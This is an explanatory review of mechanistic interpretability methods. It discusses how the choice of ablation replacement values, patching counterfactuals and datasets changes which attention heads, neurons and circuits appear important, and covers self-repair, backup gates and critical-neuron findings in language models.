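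A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, shows that the replacement value can completely change a result. The experimenter studied an SAE feature at layer 12 that activates when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The test inputs were 2,000 sequences in which a token A was followed by B and later appeared again. To find which attention head drove the feature, the experimenter ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time.

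| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 does not reduce the feature, and head 2 has the largest effect, though it had almost none under zero ablation. The methods do not always conflict, since ablating head 6 reduced a related feature by about 30% under both. These figures come from one layer of one model, and the experiment did not include resample ablation.

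The experimenter's explanation is that a zero output is unlike what later layers normally receive, so it disrupts their computation. Another possibility is that mean ablation preserves the signal it is meant to remove. The mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, every one of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes roughly the same "this is a repeat" signal on all of them, the mean contains that signal, and mean ablation restores it. Head 3 could then score near zero even if it is essential to the feature. Taking the mean over ordinary text, where most tokens are not repeats, would help distinguish the two explanations.

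Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in whole circuits. When they retested three published circuits, faithfulness scores changed considerably with apparently minor changes in method, such as the size of the dataset used to compute a mean, or whether a head's output was replaced everywhere or only along particular edges. Wang and colleagues had described the IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing whole outputs.

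Li and Janson take these disagreements as a reason to look for the one method that best measures lost information. Miller and colleagues decline to prescribe a single correct method because they think each ablation defines a somewhat different task for the circuit. The Gemma result fits their view well. Asking which head is needed to activate this feature is different from asking which head makes it vary among sequences that all contain a repeat, and head 3 could be the answer to only one of these questions.

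### The mean-activation and covariance terms

For SAE features, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, worked out which part of an ablation's effect depends on the choice between zero and the mean. Suppose a feature has strength z on a prompt, and G is the rate at which the output rises as the feature gets stronger. Zero-ablating the feature removes z units, so to a first approximation it changes the output by −zG. Averaged over prompts, this is

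E[−zG] = −E[z]·E[G] − cov(z, G).

The mean-activation term, −E[z]·E[G], is the effect expected from the feature's average strength and the output's average sensitivity to it. The covariance term, −cov(z, G), reflects whether the feature tends to be strong on prompts where the output is sensitive to it. If the feature is active at several token positions, both terms are sums over those positions.

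The covariance term can dominate when a feature is rarely active. Suppose the activation z is 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the sensitivity G is 1 on those same prompts and 0 elsewhere. The mean activation is 0.1 and the mean sensitivity is 0.01, so the mean-activation term is −0.001. The actual average effect is −0.1, a hundred times as large, and the covariance term accounts for the remaining −0.099.

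Mean ablation sets the strength to a fixed reference value r, a change of r − z. The covariance term stays the same because r is the same on every prompt. The other term becomes (r − E[z])·E[G], which is zero if r is the feature's mean on those prompts. To a first approximation, zero and mean ablation therefore differ only by r·E[G], the effect of putting back a constant amount of the feature. The same algebra applies to the output vector of a head. If the approximation held in the Gemma experiment, the entire gap between −57% and +7% would come from the constant part of head 3's output, but the approximation may be inaccurate for changes that large.

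Guo and colleagues estimated both terms for 756 pairs of a feature and a task in four models, using zero ablation.

| Model | Pairs | Covariance term is the larger | Covariance term reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

Many of the individual estimates are noisy. The covariance term was statistically distinguishable from zero in only 115 of the 743 pairs that Guo and colleagues could test. Better evidence comes from predicting the effects of real ablations. Using each prompt's own sensitivity, instead of the average over similar prompts, reduced the prediction error in all four models. The error fell from 0.054 to 0.026 in GPT-2, but only from 0.091 to 0.082 in Gemma-2-9B.

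The approximation itself can also be inaccurate. In one of their toy examples, a feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the output is z²/4. The approximation predicts that zero ablation changes the output by −1 on average, but the true average change is −0.5, because the output becomes less sensitive to the feature as the feature shrinks.

### Size-matched nulls

The size of the disturbance a replacement causes in the network is, by itself, a poor guide to its effect on the output. When Guo and colleagues ablated two features on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one disturbance was four times as large as the other but barely changed the probability of "Turkish". The smaller one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

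*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduced a control for this. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Mean ablation of a block adds the block's mean output minus its current output to the residual stream. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed. A second control keeps each entry in place and flips signs at random.

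In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, ablating a single block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, and the real ablation did significantly more damage at only one block. Much of the variation between blocks came from differences in how sensitive the network is to disturbance at each block. Disturbances of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block.

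The shuffled control can detect differences. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real and shuffled damage differed significantly in seven of 12 layers. In two of those layers, the shuffled version was worse. At the first layer, it caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally have small ones, so a size-matched disturbance is not always mild or neutral.

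The MambaVision result has two further limitations. First, ablating its blocks does little damage, which leaves little room for a difference. Relative to that damage, the content-specific part was about as large in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. Second, the shuffled vector is added to the block's normal output, which stays in the stream. Equal damage therefore means that removing the output does no more damage than adding equally large noise to it, and the output may still carry useful information.

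Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, which did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. They expected more damage because resample ablation causes a disturbance about √2 times as large. The squared distance between two independent draws is on average twice that from one draw to the mean. Yet the two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Changing the replacement value can therefore change every score and leave the ranking nearly intact, although the ranking of heads in Gemma-2-2B was not preserved in this way.

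### Does optimal ablation measure importance?

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed on a task without the component, and they describe optimal ablation as the unique answer. Their proof supports this if "without the component" means "with a constant in its place" and performance means average loss, and both conditions matter when ranking components.

Optimal, mean and resample ablation all give a score of zero to a component that writes the same vector on every input, because each method replaces that vector with an identical one. The score is zero even if the model would fail without the vector. Whether a component's output is constant depends on which inputs the researcher includes.

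For rare components, averaging over inputs affects measured importance more than the choice of replacement value does. Suppose the loss in the 0.2a + 20b model is the absolute change in the score. The best constant for b is then 0, which gives an optimal gap of 0.002. For a, any constant between −1 and 1 gives a gap of 0.2. Optimal ablation therefore rates component a as 100 times as important as b, just as zero ablation does, even though no total ablation spoofs less than optimal ablation.

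Component b looks unimportant because the method averages over inputs, not because it uses the least harmful constant. Suppose a researcher instead chooses the constant that minimizes the largest change on any input. For a, the best constant is 0, and the largest change is 0.2. For b, the best constant is 0.5, which shifts the score by 10 on every input. Any other constant causes a larger change either on the inputs where b is off or on those where it is on. Component b now scores 50 times as high as a.

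## How the choice of inputs and counterfactuals changes the ranking

Activation patching takes its replacement value from a second input, so a component's score depends on which pairs of clean and corrupted inputs the researcher chooses. As with mean and resample ablation, a component that outputs the same vector on both inputs of a pair scores zero, no matter how much the model depends on it.

In the 0.2a + 20b model, the choice of pairs alone can put either component first.

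| How the two inputs in each pair differ | Average change for a | Average change for b |
|---|---|---|
| Only in a | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only in b | 0 | 20 |
| At random | 0.2 | 0.004 |

In the second row, b scores 20 although it is almost never on. A well-chosen pair can therefore reveal a rarely active component, but to build one, a researcher must first work out what the component responds to.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This patching cannot find components that register that the answer is a country, because they behave the same way on both prompts. For this reason, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which patches models answering multiple-choice questions, uses one kind of counterfactual prompt that changes the symbol labeling the correct option and another that changes the option's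 content. More generally, Kadu and colleagues explain that an experiment can distinguish two proposed mechanisms only if they predict different outputs for some internal state that the patching reaches.

### Two corruptions of one sentence

The IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can be corrupted in several ways. Zhang and Nanda compared two of them:

- Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives another valid IOI sentence, whose answer is "John".
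- Replacing the first mention of each name with a random name gives, for example, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which no name repeats.

They restored the clean output of one head at a time, averaged the results over 500 sentences, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

| Heads in the published circuit | Second "John" replaced | First mention of each name replaced |
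|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Heads that lower the correct name's logit | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The S-Inhibition heads drop out in the last column because the corrupted sentence no longer contains "Mary". Restoring one of these heads can shift the Name Movers' attention away from "John", but there is no "Mary" for them to copy. Restoring a Name Mover's output supplies "Mary" directly. The first corruption keeps both names in the sentence, so redirecting attention is enough to restore the right answer.

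It is less obvious why two Name Movers go undetected under the first corruption, since their outputs also change. One possible reason is that the detection threshold depends on how widely the effects of all heads are spread, so a few strong S-Inhibition heads raise it for every other head.

Heimersheim and Nanda list other corruptions of this sentence. For instance, swapping the two names everywhere changes which name is the answer but keeps its position, so patching shows where the model handles the name, not its position. They recommend small changes like this for exploring what individual components do. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to depend on.

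### Random noise as the corruption

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its key tokens. This avoids the need for a suitable substitute word, but it can change which components they identify. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on a task in which GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Using logit difference as the metric, they identified five heads when they replaced "45" with "01" and eight when they added noise to "45". Only three heads appeared in both sets.

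Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean IOI sentences, the Name Movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the repeated name moved that attention to the other name, but noise left it divided, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered all of the original logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise.

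Noise does not always exaggerate the importance of particular layers. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the most important MLP layers stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with substitute words. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, substitutes made the important layers stand out more than noise did, by a factor of up to four.

The amount of noise also matters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The edges in the circuit changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues point out that the components that transmit a small deviation in the input may not be the ones that transmit a large one, so changing the amplitude changes the question being asked.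 They recommend testing a range of amplitudes instead of reporting a circuit found at one.

### Circuits from resampled data

Even with a fixed type of corruption, a component's effect varies from one pair of inputs to the next. Méloux and colleagues treat the effect as a random variable and average importance as an estimate of its mean. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent inputs would then give a standard error of about 5% of the mean. This is accurate enough to identify a strong edge, but edges close to the cutoff for inclusion can still move in or out of the circuit.

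Most circuit searches replace exact patching with a faster approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the activation. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on altered datasets, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The three tasks were IOI, the number task described above, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. They measured agreement between circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The third column below converts this index into the approximate share of edges that two equal-sized circuits have in common. The circuit error is the share of inputs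 on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Change to the dataset | Mean Jaccard index | Edges in common | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New examples from the same generator | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

The order of the first two rows is odd, because resampling with replacement is supposed to imitate drawing new examples, and circuits should therefore vary about as much in both cases. The difference may come from the size of the datasets or another detail of the set-up, so the figure of 0.561 is weak evidence that circuits are less stable under resampling than on new data. The last row is not fully comparable with the others, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

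Changing the search method made more difference than changing the data. On the number task, seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model produced seven circuits. Six had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. Circuits with very few edges in common can thus match the full model equally often. On IOI, the seven circuits had only 3 to 12 edges each and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability shows little about how the model solves the task.

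### Several mechanisms within one task

Averaging over a dataset can also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model must name the object in a particular container. For example, given a prompt that places a key in box D and a rose in box C, it must say what box D holds. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches a model with every edge ablated.

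| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's edges show that it contains two mechanisms. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. Measuring its faithfulness doesn't reveal the two mechanisms, because the circuit works on both tasks.

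Rai and colleagues next looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the prompts' complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) or subject matter (single letters instead of names). For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall in faithfulness exceeded the variation expected from sampling.

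| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All, over three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A researcher who used only one variant would therefore often find a circuit that is incomplete for another. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the share of failures may not hold for tasks in general. Most of the failures are also one-way, which is consistent with a shared mechanism to which harder variants add components.

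### Consistency and specificity

Stability also depends on the size of the chosen components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the top 10% of components by estimated patching effect. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the examples.

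Consistency here is the average share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Components | Number per model | Consistency, median | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 234 to 1,188 | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
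| Single MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Attention heads and MLPs recur from example to example, but largely because every task depends on them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLPs. Single neurons are far more task-specific, except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. But the neurons that recur on at least half the examples make up only about 4% of those that matter on any one example. SAE features, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

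These experiments used zero ablation, which could remove constant outputs that every task depends on and so make the circuits in the first row look less specific than they are. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

The contrast between the two rows also held under a second method of estimating effects, which gave a consistency of 78.4% for heads and MLPs and 4.5% for neurons. But the two methods disagreed about which heads and MLPs belong in a circuit, and changing the method altered the list of important components more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

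### Evidence for a stable core

Two circuits may have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the model should produce D. They kept the task the same and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models. They obtained 75 circuits from four frequency bands and a control condition, five model sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and three independent samples for each combination.

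The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The difference in edges was therefore misleading evidence of separate machinery for common and rare tokens. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave the same pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such a difference phantom specialization.

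Their explanation is the search algorithm, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time when doing so has little effect on the output. If two edges can serve the same function, ACDC can remove either one but must then keep the other. Small differences between samples can determine which one it keeps. Consistent with this, repeated searches within one frequency band also produced different circuits.

A failure to find specialization is convincing only if the tests could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests found differences in both edges and function. In the main experiment, the smallest advantage the tests could reliably detect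 for a circuit on its own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The tests could not detect specialization among the features inside a single head or MLP, which is where Li and Subramani's neuron results suggest looking.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examined how ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, fills in a missing amino acid when a segment of the protein occurs twice. It compared artificial sequences with exact repeats, natural proteins with exact repeats, and natural proteins whose two copies of the segment had diverged through mutation. The circuits for these inputs shared a core set of components, with some additions. A circuit needed about 14% of the model's heads and MLPs to reach 85% faithfulness on exact repeats, and about 17% on mutated ones.

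The larger circuit, found on mutated repeats, contained most of the smaller ones found on exact repeats and worked at least as well as they did on exact repeats. The smaller circuits did not fully recover performance on mutated repeats. Someone who tested only exact repeats would identify the core correctly but undervalue the components needed for mutations. Pomerants and colleagues analyzed only examples that the model completed correctly, which were 99% of natural exact repeats but 79% of mutated ones, so the hardest cases did not influence either circuit.

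### Shared edges and shared function

Two circuits with low edge overlap may still use the same mechanism, because the search may have picked different members of an interchangeable set. High overlap does not establish that two circuits share a mechanism either. Li and Subramani found substantial overlap between unrelated tasks, and Rai and colleagues found that overlap barely predicted transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

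Testing a circuit on other inputs is better evidence because it measures what the circuit can do. If the circuit also works on a second set of inputs, it contains enough components to handle them, but it may rely on different components for each set, as the mixture of addition and entity binding shows.

The result also depends on which connections are kept during the test. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Almost any circuit can appear to transfer when so much of the model is left running.

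The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Sequence completion was the only task on which all of Rai and colleagues' circuits transferred both ways, and it is a copying task much like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Transfer failed mainly when the change was to how many people a sentence mentioned, how it was phrased, or which item in a list the question concerned. These changes plausibly require extra computation, while replacing a common token with a rare one may not.

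### Gradients and ablation on longer sequences

Two measures can also rank components differently on the same inputs. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had 16 attention heads and four MLPs. Ye ranked these 20 components once by the size of the loss gradient for their weights, which measures how much the loss changes when the weights change slightly, and once by how much accuracy fell under mean ablation.

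The gradient and causal rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, and in one sorting model it was −0.18. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. On sorting, gradients tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the last. Ye calls this mismatch the gradient-causal gap. Ye computed both measures on the longer lists, so a difference between training data and new data does not explain the gap. The result does not carry over directly to EAP, which takes gradients with respect to activations and multiplies them by the difference in activations between two real inputs.

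On the reversal task, ablating the two most underrated components lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.1 for the two most overrated. This difference is partly built into the definition, because a component counted as underrated only if it ranked high under ablation. On the sorting task, ablating the overrated pair lowered accuracy more, by 25.4 points compared with 13.9 for the underrated pair.

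The components that the gradient appeared to overrate on sorting mattered as a group. Removing one of them lowered performance by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the group's loss by the average loss from one component, not by the sum of the individual losses, so the real excess is smaller. Still, the gradient correctly gave these components high scores, while ablating them one at a time did not.

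### Broader inputs and rare components

A wider range of inputs corrects some of these errors. If the prompts vary in names, positions, syntax and difficulty, fewer components score zero just because the property they respond to never changes. For example, adding mutated repeats to a set of exact repeats brings the components that handle mutations into the ranking.

Averaging over more task variants lowers the score of any component that matters for only a few of them. Suppose a component changes the logit difference by 3 on one of 32 variants and has no effect on the rest. Its average importance is 3 on a dataset of only that variant, but about 0.09 on a dataset with equal numbers of all 32. Adding more variants that the component doesn't affect lowers the average further.

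Preferring stable components makes this worse. The rule that Li and Subramani used excludes everything that matters on fewer than half of the examples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future search methods could penalize edges whose effects vary widely across a dataset. In the 0.2a + 20b model, zero-ablating a always changes the output by 0.2, so a would not be penalized. The effect of ablating b has a standard deviation of 0.2, a hundred times its mean of 0.002, so the penalty would put b even further behind a.

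Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which edges matter on each before averaging, and then finding one circuit per group. This would keep a mechanism that the model uses on a tenth of the examples from being averaged with the others. Grouping can only help if the dataset contains examples that use the mechanism. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for each variant, and a set of that size would have about a 6% chance of including at least one input on which b is on.

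## Components that back each other up, and ablations chosen to do the most damage

A more varied dataset cannot correct every low score. Some components act on many of the inputs in the dataset, but ablating them changes little because later components make up for the loss. For example, when researchers ablate the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, other heads in later layers begin copying "Mary" into the output. Wang and colleagues called these heads Backup Name Movers. Ablating a Name Mover therefore measures how well the network performs without it, which may be quite well even if that head normally copies the name. This self-repair can make a component look less important than it is, the opposite of the error that spoofing can cause.

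### Self-repair in layers and single heads

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of a chosen token, with every other component's output held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

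McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of useful input. The two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers.

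To explain the missing effect, the researchers recorded every layer's direct effect in an unaltered run, then recorded the direct effects again after ablating one layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. Late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, also pushed it down less once the layer promoting that answer was ablated.

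At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of this compensation was also quite predictable. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they prepare information for later layers.

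Ablating a component alone cannot distinguish erasure from backup, because either can produce a total effect of zero. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x is the component's contribution and f is that of later parts of the network. With erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x. With backup, f is 0 while x is intact but supplies x's usual value when x is missing, so y stays the same even though x alone produces it in the unaltered network.

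Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads are caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. Google DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and therefore favors networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

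Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a large intervention, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models they studied. Self-repair appeared in every model family, mostly for heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. The network might compensate for almost none of a head's lost contribution on one token and more than all of it on the next, where ablating the same head improved the prediction.

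Some of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. Dividing by a smaller factor then enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, the logit changes by

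(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect.

With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The ratio also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

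The rest of the compensation comes from later heads and MLPs, and a few neurons often supply much of it. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Many such neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. But the responsive neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher therefore cannot list a head's backups once and ablate them with the head on every input.

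Self-repair may happen because each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream, so a later head performs any task that an earlier head leaves undone. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this explanation when they gave the Backup Name Movers the stream that the Name Movers normally read, and the backups started copying names. They also observed informally that heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against the explanation.

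Some researchers think circuit searches can tolerate moderate self-repair, because importance is so unevenly spread among components that a strong one can lose much of its score and still clear the cutoff. This argument does not apply to components near the cutoff, or to cases where the network fully compensates for an ablated component.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three simple ways that several components can feed a later one. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one, so its inputs back each other up completely. These two gates are like the two cases in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' separate effects add up. Suppose each gate has two inputs, A and B, and normally adds 6 to the logit difference, with each input to the ADDER gate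 supplying half. Removing only A then lowers the logit difference by 6 for the AND gate, 0 for the OR gate and 3 for the ADDER gate.

| Gate | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating B | Loss from ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| ADDER | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The AND, OR and ADDER gates contribute equally, but ablating one component at a time ranks the members of the AND gate first and those of the OR gate last. The two AND scores add up to 12, twice the gate's actual contribution, and the two OR scores add up to 0. If the network compensates for 70% of the loss from ablating a layer, that layer falls between the OR and ADDER rows.

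Noising alone misses OR gates and denoising alone misses AND gates, so Chen and colleagues compare the two searches to classify a circuit's edges. They label an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND, so they keep the two circuits about the same size.

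They checked the classification on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing a second ADDER edge markedly increased the damage. The edges of an OR gate also almost all came from components with the same role in the published IOI circuit, as one would expect of backups, whereas AND gates typically joined components with different roles.

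A circuit can be faithful with only one member of each OR gate. When researchers remove such a circuit from the full model, the backups it left out keep the behavior going. Chen and colleagues built circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks, using noising alone and both methods combined. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones, but removing them damaged the model more. For two of the three search algorithms, the combined circuits also varied considerably less between random seeds, which fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' explanation of why repeated searches produce different circuits.

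Pairs of edges are still a small part of the problem. A set of 10,000 components contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Researchers cannot test every group, so any practical search needs a way to guess which components belong together.

### Three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage search to find the components whose ablation would do the most damage, guessing which ones these were by their sensitivity to noise. They measured damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

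1. They took one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added strong random noise to its token vectors 100 times, and ranked all neurons by how much their activations changed on average.
2. They set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped when perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters and, by the paper's count, over 1.1 billion neurons, the search stopped at three neurons. Setting those three to zero raised perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles from 10.23 to about 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. In Gemma-7B, disabling three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes this rise, which it describes as up to 20 orders of magnitude, to the 72-billion-parameter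 model. Across the 21 models, the search stopped at between 3 and 45 neurons, and the number did not follow model size.

For two smaller models, the researchers also tested every subset of the four neurons they had found.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
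| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

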